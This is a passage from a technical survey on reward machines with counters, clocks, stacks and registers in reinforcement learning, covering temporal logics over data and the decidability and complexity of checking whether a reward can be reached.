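If x = 1.2 and y = 0.5, y reaches 1 before x reaches 2. The same is true for x = 1.1 and y = 0.9, because y again has the larger fractional part. A guard can become true or false only when a clock reaches or leaves a whole number, so both pairs of values satisfy the same guards in the same order.

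This works because all clocks advance at the same rate and guards compare them only with constants. The equal rates preserve the order of the clocks' fractional parts until a clock reaches a whole number or the machine resets one. The comparisons with constants make all clock values above M equivalent. An algorithm can therefore decide reachability using polynomial memory. If the machine could stop some clocks while others kept running, the order of the fractional parts would no longer determine what happens next, and Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved in the 1990s that reachability is then undecidable. With digital time, reachability remains decidable even if clocks can stop, because the cap at M leaves only finitely many values.

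### Learning with regions

Regions preserve the order of events but not the exact waiting times, which affect the return. Roy and colleagues therefore add the corner points of each region, the whole-number points on its boundary. The region containing x = 1.2 and y = 0.5 is a triangle with corners (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The agent chooses a whole-number delay and a neighbouring region, which together mean waiting until just before or just after a particular moment. The alternative is to divide time into equal steps. With steps of 0.2 and M = 15, each clock has 76 values up to M, and two clocks have 5,776 combinations.

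Roy and colleagues prove that Q-learning on the corner points finds a policy whose return is within any chosen ε of the best, if the number of decisions is bounded and γ is close enough to 1. They need the condition on γ because their proof approximates the discounted return by a linear function of the decision times.

For a single run, the condition is unnecessary. Replacing each decision time t with z = γᵗ makes the return exactly linear in the new variables. A guard such as t₂ − t₁ ≤ c becomes z₂ ≥ γᶜz₁, which is also linear. For every γ, the highest return, or the limit that returns approach if there is no highest one, is therefore at a corner of the region defined by the guards.

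The experiments used two standard grid environments, Taxi with 500 states and Frozen Lake with 64, and two timed tasks in each:

| Task | Digital product | States visited | Real-time product | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, first task | 51,000 | 1,050 | 1,402,500 | 3,148 |
| Taxi, second task | 127,500 | 910 | 23,358,000 | 2,990 |
| Frozen Lake, first task | 13,056 | 1,693 | 2,242,368 | 5,763 |
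| Frozen Lake, second task | 768 | 174 | 2,880 | 247 |

The agents visited only a small part of the larger products, and training took between 35 seconds and six minutes. Counterfactual experience with other clock values and delays led to higher returns and shorter episodes. Corner points often gave higher returns than digital time when the task required long or precisely timed waits. Agents using ordinary reward machines got lower returns, but they had no way to wait.

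A further Taxi experiment compared two machines with the same clocks and time limits but different rewards. The taxi had to pick up its passenger after at least 12 time units, reach a green zone within the next 15, and arrive at the destination within another 15. An agent rewarded only at the end did not learn the task reliably, but adding rewards for each stage made learning reliable.

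## Writing the task in temporal logic with arithmetic, stored values or nesting

A designer has to define the states and updates of a machine with registers or clocks by hand. A compiler can do that work if the task is written as a temporal-logic formula, but ordinary LTLf cannot express numerical conditions because its propositions are only true or false. It can use the event "battery low" but cannot compare the battery level with the distance to the dock. Some extensions only make the propositions richer, so a finite machine is still enough. Others also add unbounded memory, which makes some checks undecidable.

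### Lookahead turns a variable into a counter

In *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, Geatti, Gianola and Gigante (2022) replace the propositions of LTLf with first-order formulas over a theory. A theory fixes a type of value and the operations on it, such as whole numbers with addition and comparison in linear integer arithmetic. In the resulting logic, LTLf modulo theories, one can write "x < y until y = 0".

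The logic also has a lookahead operator, which refers to a variable's value at the next step. If x′ is the next value of x, the following formula makes x count from 0 to 42:

x = 0 and (x′ = x + 1 until x = 42)

The last step of a finite run has no next value. At that step, a condition with strong lookahead is false and one with weak lookahead is true. "Always x′ = x + 1" therefore needs weak lookahead, because no finite run can satisfy the strong version.

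A variable d can count letters and coffees in the same way, if each step has at most one of them:

- At the start, d = 0.
- Always, d′ = d + 1 if the step has a letter, d′ = d − 1 if it has a coffee, and d′ = d otherwise.
- Eventually, the agent is in the office and d = 0.

The environment doesn't contain d, so the reward machine has to store it, and d has no upper limit. Lookahead on a variable that the agent can observe takes much less memory. For example, "the speed never changes by more than 2 in one step" compares v′ with v, and a labelling function that reads the states before and after each step can check this without storing anything.

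Geatti and colleagues prove that, without lookahead, the logic can describe only the patterns of true and false propositions that LTLf can. Their example of what lookahead adds is "p is true at every even-numbered step". LTLf cannot express this, but a two-state machine can check it, so the example, unlike the formula with d, doesn't show a need for unbounded memory.

### When the satisfiability check stops

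A formula that no sequence of values can satisfy never produces a reward, so it is useful to check satisfiability before training. Satisfiability is undecidable for formulas with lookahead and whole-number arithmetic. Two variables that a formula can raise, lower and compare with 0 can act as the two counters of a Minsky machine. Geatti and colleagues use a different proof, based on a numeric planning problem that Malte Helmert proved undecidable in 2002.

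If the underlying theory is decidable, satisfiability is still semi-decidable. Geatti and colleagues' program, BLACK, tries longer and longer runs. For each length, it makes a separate copy of every variable for each step and passes the resulting formula to a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which searches for values that satisfy it. When a counter had to reach a target value, BLACK found solutions for targets up to 2,590 within five minutes.

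The search may never end on an unsatisfiable formula. "Always x > 3, and eventually x < 2" is impossible, but at every length BLACK can postpone the second condition to a later step. *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)* (Geatti, Gianola and colleagues, 2023) added a rule that stops many such searches. At each step, the procedure works out the remaining obligations and the set of values that the variables could now have. It abandons a branch if the obligations are the same as at an earlier step and the new set lies inside the earlier one, because the steps in between made no progress.

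Suppose x starts below 0 and y starts at 1, and the formula requires y to rise and x not to rise at each step until the two are equal. After one step, the possible values are x < 0 and y > 1. The possible values are the same after two steps, so the search stops with the answer "no". The rule doesn't help with "x = 0 and (x′ = x + 1 until x = −1)". There, x can only be 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, so no set of possible values lies inside an earlier one.

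Geatti and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops for five classes of formula, as long as the theory is decidable:

- *No lookahead.* All conditions concern a single step.
- *No repeated conditions.* The only temporal operators are "next", "weak next" and "eventually". An example is "eventually fuel′ < fuel − 5", which detects a leak.
- *Only comparisons in the repeated parts.* With real-valued variables, the conditions that "until" or "always" repeats may compare a variable only with another variable or a constant, as in "height′ ≥ height until height > 2".
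- *Only remainders in the repeated parts.* With whole numbers, the repeated conditions may test remainders, such as whether x and y leave the same remainder when divided by 3.
- *Bounded lookback.* Chains of values that depend on one another have at most some fixed length k. An algorithm can check this for a given k, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a suitable k exists.

The counter belongs to none of these classes, because it repeats an addition and each value depends on the one before.

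### The parking task without lookahead

In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) remove lookahead so that they can compile formulas into finite reward machines. They argue that conditions on the data should describe only what the agent can see now, and that the temporal operators can handle the order of subtasks.

In their example, a car must reach point A and then point B without leaving a safe strip of the car park. The formula has three conditions:

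- α₁: x_min ≤ x ≤ x_max
- α₂: (x − x_A)² + (y − y_A)² < r_A²
- α₃: (x − x_B)² + (y − y_B)² < r_B²

Replacing each condition with a letter gives the LTLf formula "always α₁, and eventually (α₂ and eventually α₃)". An ordinary LTLf compiler turns this into a DFA with four states: nothing reached, A reached, both reached, and safety violated. During training, an SMT solver acts as the labelling function. It checks which letters are true at the car's current position and passes them to the DFA.

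Suppose the strip runs from x = −0.3 to x = 0.3, A is at (−0.2, −0.08), B is at (0.2, 0.08), and both radii are 0.03. One run could be:

| Position | α₁ | α₂ | α₃ | DFA state after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | true | false | false | nothing reached |
| (−0.19, −0.07) | true | true | false | A reached |
| (0.10, 0.05) | true | false | false | A reached |
| (0.21, 0.09) | true | false | true | both reached |

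For conditions like these, the solver only substitutes numbers and compares the results, which a short program could also do. The solver is more useful when a condition contains quantifiers or combines different kinds of data, such as a position, a parcel's identifier and its weight.

Replacing the conditions with letters loses the relations between them. "Always x > 3, and eventually x < 2" is contradictory, but it becomes "always p, and eventually q", which is satisfiable if p and q are independent. Someone who checks only the compiled DFA would miss the contradiction. The solver can fix this by testing each combination of letters once, at most 2ⁿ for n letters, and removing the impossible ones from the DFA.

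The result is a finite machine with richer propositions but no additional memory of earlier steps. Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines have the same limit, because their arithmetic conditions also concern only the current step.

### Four ways to replay the car's experience

A reward that arrives only at the end of a task is hard to find by trial and error. Olivieri and colleagues therefore compared four ways of filling the replay buffer, the store of past steps from which a neural-network learner trains:

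- *Plain replay* stores only what happened.
- *Counterfactual replay* also copies each step for the other DFA states, as in Toro Icarte and colleagues' method.
- *Hindsight replay* takes the last state of a run and adds a copy of the run in which that state was the goal. Even a failed run then contains a success.
- *Combined replay* makes the counterfactual copies first and then applies hindsight to the real run and the copies.

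They trained each method 20 times on four parking tasks and plotted the success rates as curves. The main differences were:

| Task | What the car must do | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| task_1 | Pass A, then reach a position | Counterfactual replay was level with the best methods |
| task_2 | Pass A and B in either order, then reach a position | Counterfactual replay was level with the best methods, and hindsight replay also did well |
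| parking_1 | Pass A, then park at a given angle | Plain replay failed, and counterfactual replay was behind both methods with hindsight |
| parking_2 | Pass A and B in either order, then park at a given angle | Only combined replay learned a successful policy |

Olivieri and colleagues also cite parking_2 as a task where hindsight replay alone performed well, which is hard to reconcile with the last result. No method was consistently best on the three simulated robot-arm tasks, but combined replay learned faster on two of them.

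All four methods used the same formulas and solver, so the experiments measure the benefit of replay, not of the logic. A correct hand-written labelling function would have produced the same rewards.

An explicit formula makes a specification easier to inspect. In the two tasks with a parking angle, the car succeeds if a weighted sum of its errors in position and angle is below 0.0144. The weights on the sine and cosine of the angle are only 0.02, so a car in exactly the right position can be about 33 degrees off and still count as parked.

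### Rewards for partly true formulas

A formula can also give the agent feedback before the task is complete. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a version of LTLf in which every proposition has a value between 0 and 1. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "not" subtracts the value from 1, "eventually" takes the highest value in the run, and "always" takes the lowest. The resulting value resembles the robustness score of signal temporal logic, but has a fixed scale.

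The compiler builds a quantitative reward monitor, a finite-state machine with registers that store the highest and lowest values so far. For a pole balanced on a cart, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians. The formula "always balanced" has weight 4, so the reward at each step is 4 times the lowest value of "balanced" so far. If the angles are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.05 radians, "balanced" is 0.90, 0.52 and 0.76. The register for the lowest value holds 0.90, 0.52 and 0.52, so the rewards are 3.6, 2.1 and 2.1.

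Like the minima in SPECTRL, these registers can take only finitely many values in a finite environment, and subtracting from 1 at most doubles the number of values. However, the agent needs to know the register values. With the pole at 0.05 radians, it earns 2.1 if the pole previously tilted to 0.10, but 3.0 if the pole never tilted further than 0.05. Adalat and Belardinelli define the product using only the environment state and the monitor's finite state, which are the same in both cases. The reward is therefore not Markovian in this product, although they state that a policy without further memory is optimal there. Adding the register values to the product state makes the reward Markovian.

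They trained agents in 12 standard environments and measured average task completion during training. The quantitative monitor beat a true-or-false monitor in 11 of them, though often by less than two percentage points. The exception was Frozen Lake, where it scored 59.0 per cent against 62.2 per cent. The largest gap was 94.8 per cent against 4.8 per cent on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. But the quantitative specification there also rewarded upward speed and gave the goal five times the weight, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of partial truth. The environments' own hand-written rewards did better than the quantitative monitor in nine of the 12.

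### Storing a value for later

Three other logics do add memory that can grow without limit. They come from program verification, and the work that introduced or analysed them covers satisfiability and model checking, not the training of agents. Model checking determines whether every run of a given system satisfies a formula.

The first of these logics extends LTL with the freeze quantifier, which stores the current event's value in a register so that a later part of the formula can test for an equal value. Demri and Lazić, in *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata*, study it on runs where each event carries a value from an infinite set, such as a parcel number. A reward designer could adapt their sample formula to deliveries:

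always (if the agent picks up a parcel, store its number; after that, no pickup has this number, and eventually a delivery has it)

The run "pick up 7, pick up 3, deliver 7" fails, because the agent never delivers parcel 3.

One register is enough for the formula because "always" starts a separate check, with its own copy of the register, at every pickup. A machine that monitors the run must track all these checks at once, and the number of undelivered parcels has no limit. Demri and Lazić point out that a register automaton reading the run once from left to right cannot even check that all values are different, however many registers it has. If the environment has only finitely many parcel numbers, a finite machine can monitor the run, but it may need one state for every set of parcels.

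Whether any run satisfies a formula depends on the number of registers and the length of the runs:

| Runs | One register | Two registers |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Decidable, but at extreme cost | Semi-decidable |
| Infinite | Undecidable, though an algorithm can confirm every "no" | Undecidable, and no algorithm can confirm every "yes" or every "no" |

These results apply to formulas that refer only to the present and future. The complexity of the decidable case is not primitive recursive, meaning it grows faster than any function computable with only loops whose number of iterations is fixed before they start.

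The proof represents counters with matching values. Suppose each letter has its own number, each coffee has the number of the letter it answers, and the counter is the number of unanswered letters. With one register, a formula can require all letters to have different numbers, all coffees to have different numbers, and every earlier letter to have its coffee before a zero test. It cannot also require every coffee to have an earlier letter. A coffee without a letter should lower the counter but leaves it unchanged, so the counter can be too high. Machines with this error cannot simulate a computer exactly, so the question remains decidable on finite runs. With a second register, or an operator for "at some earlier time", a formula can rule out the error, and the question becomes undecidable.

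### Matching the start and end of a subtask

CaRet, a logic that Alur, Etessami and Madhusudan (2004) introduced for programs with procedures, extends LTL with operators that follow calls and returns. Its "abstract next" operator jumps from a call to the matching return and skips everything in between. A reward designer could treat subtasks as calls and write:

always (if a subtask starts with a clean workbench, then at its matching return the workbench is clean)

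Suppose the agent starts an assembly job with a clean workbench, makes a mess, and then starts a drilling job. The workbench may still be dirty when the drilling ends, but it has to be clean when the assembly ends. A machine therefore has to store one bit for every open subtask. This takes a stack if subtasks can call themselves without a depth limit, but a finite machine is enough if the depth is limited, as in Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' hierarchies.

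*First Order and Temporal Logics for Nested Words* (Alur, Arenas and colleagues, 2008) includes conditions on the start and end of a procedure, and stack inspection, among the uses of logics for nested words. Stack inspection could express the rule "the agent uses the drill only while a job that permits drilling is open".

Alur and colleagues show that model checking with this memory takes time polynomial in the size of the model and exponential in the size of the formula, the same as for ordinary LTL. It stays decidable because the events mark which steps are calls and which are returns. The program's stack and the one needed for the formula therefore grow and shrink together, so a single stack can store both. If the formula could use a stack that moved independently of the program's, the check would have to track two stacks, which can simulate a Turing machine, and model checking would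 be undecidable.

The treasure maze task can be expressed in CaRet only if the labels distinguish the way out from the way back, because "up" is a call on the way out and a return on the way back. With labels such as "up, outbound", four formulas require the matching return of each outbound move to be the opposite move.

### Sums and averages over the run

*Temporal Specifications with Accumulative Values* (Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) adds conditions on a running total, such as Sum(v) ≥ c, and on a running average to temporal logic. If v is 1 for a letter, −1 for a coffee and 0 otherwise, "always (if the agent is in the office, then Sum(v) = 0)" requires equal numbers of letters and coffees whenever the agent is in the office. The equality means that Sum(v) ≥ 0 and Sum(−v) ≥ 0 both hold. An average needs no separate kind of memory, because the average of v is at least c exactly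 when the sum of v − c is at least 0. An extension that controls when the total accumulates can also express a limit on the average time between a request and its fulfilment.

Model checking becomes undecidable when LTL includes these conditions. Laroussinie and colleagues found the same for temporal logic in which formulas can subtract one count from another. In both cases, a formula can test a total repeatedly during one run, which is enough to simulate a counter machine with zero tests.

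Boker and colleagues recover decidability with a restricted branching-time logic, which describes the different ways a run can continue. It includes "some continuation eventually reaches φ" and "φ is always true on every continuation", but not "some continuation keeps φ true until ψ". The office formula fits this restriction. An algorithm can show a violation by finding one point where the agent is in the office and the total is wrong, so it doesn't have to test the total repeatedly on the way there.

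Discounting is easier to handle than summing. *Discounting in LTL* (2014) gives a formula a lower value the longer it takes to be fulfilled. Model checking remains decidable, and the paper shows that for the usual exponential discount it is no more complex than for ordinary LTL. Suppose "eventually coffee" is worth 0.9ᵗ if the coffee arrives after t steps, and the specifier requires a value of at least 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 and 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, the coffee must arrive within six steps, and the check can ignore the rest of the run. A running total has no such cut-off, because an event from a thousand steps ago counts as much as one from the last step.

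## Building the product and checking that the reward can be reached

A correct specification is still useless if the environment cannot produce the events it requires. If the task requires the agent to return by the same route but the treasure room locks behind it, no amount of training will help. With an ordinary reward machine, a breadth-first search of the product of the environment and the machine finds such mistakes. With counters, a stack or real-valued clocks, the product usually has infinitely many states, so this search may never end. Another algorithm can replace the search for some kinds of memory, but no algorithm works for others.

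### The product still has a finite description

With k counters, the product states ⟨s, u⟩ become ⟨s, u, c⟩, where c lists the counter values. Transitions keep their probabilities, as in the finite product. For a stack, Varricchione and colleagues use the same construction with the whole stack in place of c. The construction only requires that every sequence of silent moves ends, because otherwise the environment step would have no next state.

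If the environment is finite, only the memory is infinite. There are finitely many pairs ⟨s, u⟩, and each can serve as a control state of the product. The product with a one-counter machine is then a one-counter system, and the product with a stack machine is a pushdown system, so algorithms for those systems apply directly. To check whether a particular reward can be reached, the specifier adds a new control state, redirects every transition that gives the reward to that state, and checks whether the system can reach it.

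In one version of the letter task (N As, one B, then N Cs) on a 5 by 5 grid, the A turns into a B with probability ½ each time the agent sees it. The environment has 25 positions and two possible letters in the changing cell, so it has 50 states. Pairing these with the machine's two working states gives 100 control states, and "paid" adds one more, so the product has 101 control states and one counter.

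As with ordinary reward machines, the specifier needs a known, finite environment. The check uses only which transitions are possible, not their probabilities. Sampled runs from a simulator can show that a reward is reachable but not that it is unreachable, because the sample may miss a rare transition. An unbounded quantity in the environment, such as the charge in a battery with no maximum capacity, counts as extra memory, so a one-counter machine in such an environment produces a system with two counters.

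### One counter

The one-counter case is decidable because the search can be limited in length. In *Shortest paths in one-counter systems*, Chistikov, Czerwiński and colleagues (2015) consider systems that can test for zero and change the counter by at most 1 per step. If such a system with n control states can reach a given control state from a counter value of 0, it can do so within 14n² steps.

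The counter cannot exceed 14n² in 14n² steps, so a search limited to that many steps covers at most n × (14n² + 1) configurations. For the letter task, the limit is 142,814 steps and about 14 million configurations. If the search has not found the reward within the step limit, no run earns it.

The proof shortens any run that exceeds the limit. If the counter climbs high, the run contains a loop that raises it by some amount A and a later loop that lowers it by some amount B. Repeating both loops keeps the counter well above 0 between them, so parts of the run there can be safely cut. If the cuts change the counter by a multiple of the greatest common divisor of A and B, repeating the loops a different number of times cancels the change.

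The shortest run can be this long, up to a constant factor. One of Chistikov and colleagues' examples corresponds to an agent that collects one letter per cell on a one-way loop of ten cells and can leave only after a complete round. It then delivers one letter per cell on a loop of nine cells and earns the reward if it has no letters left at the end of a round. The number of letters must be a multiple of both 10 and 9, so the agent needs at least 90 letters and 181 steps. The system has only 21 control states, but someone who tested it with up to 50 letters would wrongly conclude that the reward was unreachable.

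Counting reward automata can also add larger numbers in one transition. *Reachability in Succinct and Parametric One-Counter Automata* (Haase, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2009) shows that the difficulty of checking reachability then depends on how these numbers are written in the input. In unary, where 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols, the problem is NL-complete, so it needs very little memory and at most polynomial time. In binary, where 1,000 takes ten digits, it is NP-complete, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

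Checking whether a reward is reachable can be as hard as the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Suppose a robot passes a row of shelves, can take or leave the parcel on each, and gets the reward only if the parcels it takes weigh exactly c in total. The reward is reachable if and only if some subset of the weights adds up to c. With weights of 3, 5 and 9, a total of 12 is reachable and a total of 10 is not.

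Haase and colleagues also allow some updates to be unknown whole numbers, and reachability is still decidable. A specifier who hasn't decided how many coffees a tray holds can therefore check whether any tray size makes the reward reachable.

### A stack

The number of possible stack contents grows exponentially with the stack's length, so listing them soon becomes impractical. *Reachability Analysis of Pushdown Automata* (Bouajjani, Esparza and Maler, 1997) avoids this by working backwards from the goal and using a finite automaton to represent infinite sets of configurations.

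For example, suppose an agent starts in cell 0 of a three-cell corridor, the treasure is in cell 2, and the agent must return by the same route. The control states combine the agent's cell with the machine state, "out" or "back". The stack symbols are R for a move right, L for a move left and # for the bottom. The goal is to reach the control state "back 0" with # on top of the stack.

| Control state | Top symbol | Move | Next control state | Replacement for the top symbol |
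|---|---|---|---|---|
| out 0 | any z | right | out 1 | Rz |
| out 1 | any z | left | out 0 | Lz |
| out 1 | any z | right, to the treasure | back 2 | Rz |
| back 2 | R | left | back 1 | nothing |
| back 1 | R | left | back 0 | nothing |
| back 1 | L | right | back 2 | nothing |
| back 0 | L | right | back 1 | nothing |

A simple backward search, which lists the configurations one move before the goal, then two moves before it, and so on, may never end. If a system's only rule removes a symbol and the goal is an empty stack, every round of the search adds a stack one symbol taller than the last.

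The finite automaton avoids this. It starts in the state named after the current control state and reads the stack from top to bottom. At first it has one arrow, from "back 0" to "goal", labelled #. The algorithm then applies a single rule, called saturation, until nothing changes:

*If a move takes control state p with top symbol z to control state p′ and replaces z with w, and the automaton can read w from p′ to some state q, add an arrow from p to q labelled z.*

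In the corridor, this happens as follows:

1. The last four moves replace the top symbol with nothing, and reading nothing leaves the automaton where it is. They give the arrows back 2 –R→ back 1, back 1 –R→ back 0, back 1 –L→ back 2 and back 0 –L→ back 1.
2. The move to the treasure replaces z with Rz and leads to "back 2". From there, the automaton can read RR to "back 0" and RL to "back 2". The algorithm adds out 1 –R→ back 0 and out 1 –L→ back 2.
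3. The move from cell 0 replaces z with Rz and leads to "out 1". From there, the automaton can now read R# to "goal" and RL to "back 1". The algorithm adds out 0 –#→ goal and out 0 –L→ back 1.
4. The remaining move, left from "out 1", gives only arrows that already exist, so the algorithm stops.

The agent starts in "out 0" with # on the stack. The automaton reads # from "out 0" to "goal", so the reward is reachable. With its nine arrows, the automaton also accepts infinitely many other configurations, such as "back 0" with the stack LR#, LRLR# or any longer repetition of LR followed by #.

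If the treasure room locks behind the agent, the move from "back 2" is removed. The algorithm then adds only three arrows to the original one, and none of them starts at "out 0", so the reward is unreachable. A forward search would never show this, because the agent can walk between cells 0 and 1 forever, making the stack taller and taller.

Saturation always ends because it adds arrows but no states. Bouajjani and colleagues show that it takes polynomial time. *Efficient Algorithms for Model Checking Pushdown Systems* (Esparza, Hansel and colleagues, 2000) gives a version that takes time proportional to q²d, where q is the number of states in the automaton and d is the number of rules. An open 5 by 5 maze has 51 automaton states and at most 480 rules, so q²d is about 1.25 million, compared with about 1.5 trillion stacks of up to 20 moves.

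The check can be fast even when the shortest successful run is very long. Suppose the machine can replace a symbol a₂₀ with two copies of a₁₉, each a₁₉ with two copies of a₁₈, and so on down to a₀, which it can remove. Emptying a stack that holds one a₂₀ takes about 2.1 million moves, but saturation needs only 21 arrows to show that the stack can be emptied.

In a task that never ends, the specifier may also want to know whether the agent can earn a reward infinitely often. Esparza and colleagues' algorithm looks for a control state and top symbol from which a run can earn the reward and return to the same state and symbol without using anything further down the stack, so that it can repeat the loop for ever. The same method, applied only to silent moves, finds every configuration from which the machine could make them for ever.

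These results do not conflict with Hahn and colleagues' statement that reachability is undecidable for recursive MDPs with several exits, which are equivalent to MDPs with a stack. Their statement concerns what policies can achieve when chance is involved, while reward reachability requires only that some run of positive probability earns the reward.

### Clocks

With digital time, Roy and colleagues cap the clock values, so ordinary graph search still works. With real-valued time, the search uses regions of clock values instead of exact ones. Each node combines a control state with a region, and each edge represents either time passing or an action.

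For "deliver the coffee within ten time units", one clock has 22 regions: each whole number from 0 to 10, each of the ten gaps between them, and everything above 10. On a 5 by 5 grid with the machine states "no coffee", "coffee" and "done", the graph has 25 × 3 × 22 = 1,650 nodes.

The number of nodes grows exponentially with the number of clocks. Even in digital time, ten clocks with a largest constant of 10 have 12¹⁰ combinations of values, or about 62 billion. An algorithm can store only a few at a time and recompute the others when needed, which takes polynomial memory but possibly exponential time. Rajeev Alur and David Dill, who introduced the region construction, proved that reachability for timed automata is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

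### Two counters and the halting problem

With two counters and zero tests, no algorithm can check reward reachability in every case. The proof turns any two-counter program into a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 exactly when the program halts. Consider this program, with both counters starting at 0:

1. Add 1 to x and go to 2.
2. Add 1 to x and go to 3.
3. If x = 0, halt. Otherwise, subtract 1 from x and go to 4.
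4. Add 1 to y and go to 3.

The reward machine has one working state per instruction. The environment has a single state and a single action, and every step produces the event "tick".

| State | Zero test | Change | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | x + 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | any | x + 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | x = 0 | none | end | 1 |
| 3 | x > 0 | x − 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | any | y + 1 | 3 | 0 |

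The machine gives the reward on the seventh tick. If instruction 4 added 1 to x instead of y, the program would never halt and the reward would be unreachable. That case is easy to recognise because the program keeps returning to the same configuration, but other programs run forever without repeating one.

The same translation works for every two-counter program, so an algorithm for reward reachability would decide which of these programs halt. Two-counter programs can simulate any Turing machine, so the algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Reward reachability is therefore undecidable, though it is still semi-decidable.

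The machine in this proof makes no silent moves, so banning them doesn't help. It carries out one instruction per environment step and ignores the content of the event. Unlike recognising a reversed path, reaching a reward can take any number of steps, so the environment can supply as many as the program needs.

### Counters that change direction a limited number of times

The program above can imitate a computer only if its counters can switch between rising and falling any number of times. Many tasks don't need this. In the letter task, the counter rises while the agent sees As and falls while it sees Cs, so it changes direction once. *Reversal-bounded multicounter machines and their decision problems* (Ibarra, 1978) introduced machines that can have any number of counters and test them for zero, but in which each counter changes direction at most r times, for some fixed r. Reachability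 is decidable for these machines.

The mail task also meets this condition, because each of its two counters rises in one stage and falls in the next. A specifier can check the condition on the machine's diagram. If no loop both raises and lowers the same counter, there is a fixed limit on how many times each counter can change direction.

Baumann, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *Unboundedness problems for machines with reversal-bounded counters*, convert these machines efficiently into machines with integer counters, which may go below zero and must all be 0 at the end. A falling counter that reaches 0 stays there until it next rises, so the new machine can guess when this happens and stop changing the counter, without testing for zero during the run. If the guess is wrong, the counter isn't 0 at the end and the run is rejected. Each rise and the fall that follows it need their own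 integer counter.

With integer counters, the order of the changes no longer matters, only how often the run uses each transition. These counts are the unknowns in a system of linear equations. The run must leave each control state as often as it enters it, except at the start and end, and the changes to each counter must add up to 0. The transitions must also join into one path. In the example with the two loops, x rounds of the first loop and y rounds of the second give 10x = 9y. The smallest positive solution is x = 9 and y = 10, which an algorithm can find without simulating all 181 steps.

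Reachability for these machines is in NP, and Baumann and colleagues' results give the same bound if the machine also has a stack. They apply the limit r to the run rather than the machine, so a specifier can use the method on any counter machine. A positive answer proves that the reward is reachable, but after a negative answer the reward may still be reachable by a run in which some counter changes direction more than r times.

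Several extensions keep reachability decidable:

- *One unrestricted counter.* According to *An analysis of the nonemptiness problem for classes of reversal-bounded multicounter machines*, removing the limit from one counter usually changes the complexity little.
- *Comparisons between counters.* Ibarra, Su and colleagues (2000), in *Counter Machines*, allow tests of linear relations, such as 3x − 5y < 12. A machine can therefore test "at least twice as many coffees as letters" directly.
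- *One counter that must not go below zero.* *Reachability in VASS Extended with Integer Counters* (2026) adds a counter of this kind, without zero tests, to any number of integer counters. The problem is NP-complete.

### Counters without zero tests

If the counters must be able to switch between increasing and decreasing any number of times, the specifier can give up zero tests instead. The machine is then a vector addition system with states (VASS), which blocks any transition that would make a counter negative. The difficulty of checking that the reward can be reached depends on whether the reward requires exact counter values.

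The task "make at least three more coffees than you deliver, then enter the office" only requires the final counter values to be high enough. Deciding whether a run can reach such values is called coverability. Charles Rackoff proved in 1978 that this takes at most exponential memory, because if any successful run exists, there is one of at most doubly exponential length. *Coverability in VASS Revisited* (2023) improved his bound on that length.

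"Finish with as many coffees as letters" requires the counter to be exactly 0 at the end. Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that checking whether counters can reach exact values is decidable, but the complexity remained open for another 40 years. Leroux and Schmitz gave an upper bound in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019). Czerwiński and Orlikowski proved a matching lower bound in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021), as did Leroux independently. The worst-case running time grows like the Ackermann function, which eventually exceeds any fixed tower of exponentials.

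This cost applies when the number of counters has no limit. A reward machine usually has only a few, and the bounds are then much lower. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *3-VASS Reachability is in EXPSPACE*, list them:

| Counters | Numbers in unary | Numbers in binary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NL-complete | NP-complete |
| 2 | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| 3 | NP-hard, at most exponential memory | PSPACE-hard, at most exponential memory |
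| d ≥ 4 | at most level d of the fast-growing hierarchy | at most level d of the fast-growing hierarchy |

At level 3 of this hierarchy, the complexity is a tower of exponentials whose height depends on the input. Until 2025, this was also the best known upper bound for three counters. With nine or more counters, the worst case requires such a tower. For larger numbers of counters d, *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability* (2026) describes a wide gap between the known lower bounds, at a level proportional to d/2, and the upper bounds, at level d.

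Even three counters can produce very long runs. In a two-state example, the first loop moves units from the third counter to the second, and the second loop adds two units to the third counter for each one it takes from the second. Each complete round doubles the third counter and adds 1 to the first. Reaching the values (20, 0, 2²⁰) takes more than two million steps.

*Reachability in Five-Dimensional Vector Addition Systems Is PSPACE-Complete* (Chen, Fu and Fu, 2026) adds little for reward machines. It covers five counters, but only in systems with a single control state. A product has many control states, and the standard way to remove them adds three counters. The result therefore covers products with two counters, for which the same complexity was already known.

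Reachability remains decidable with some kinds of zero test. *Reachability and Related Problems in Vector Addition Systems with Nested Zero Tests* (Guttenberg, Czerwiński and Lasota, 2025) gives an algorithm with an Ackermannian upper bound for machines that can test whether the first counter is zero, whether the first two are both zero, whether the first three are all zero, and so on. These tests would be enough for a mail task that restarts every day, in which the counters can switch between rising and falling any number of times. The machine tests the first counter before the deliveries begin and both counters when they end.

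A specifier can also combine a stack with counters that have no zero tests, for example to express "return by the same route, and never deliver more coffees than you have made". *PVASS Reachability is Decidable* (Guttenberg, Keskin and Meyer, 2025) proved that reachability is decidable for this combination, which had been a long-standing open problem. The paper's upper bound is even higher than the Ackermann function. According to *Solving the Reachability Problem for Branching Vector Addition Systems* (2026), decidability is still open for unordered data nets, in which each counted item also carries a value, such as a parcel number.

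### Limits on the run

If every episode has at most H steps, the agent can earn a reward only if it is reachable within H steps. A finite search can check this, even for machines with several counters and zero tests. The limit that Bester and colleagues place on the counters keeps the search small. With 100 control states, two counters that change by at most 1 per step and H = 200, the search covers about four million configurations.

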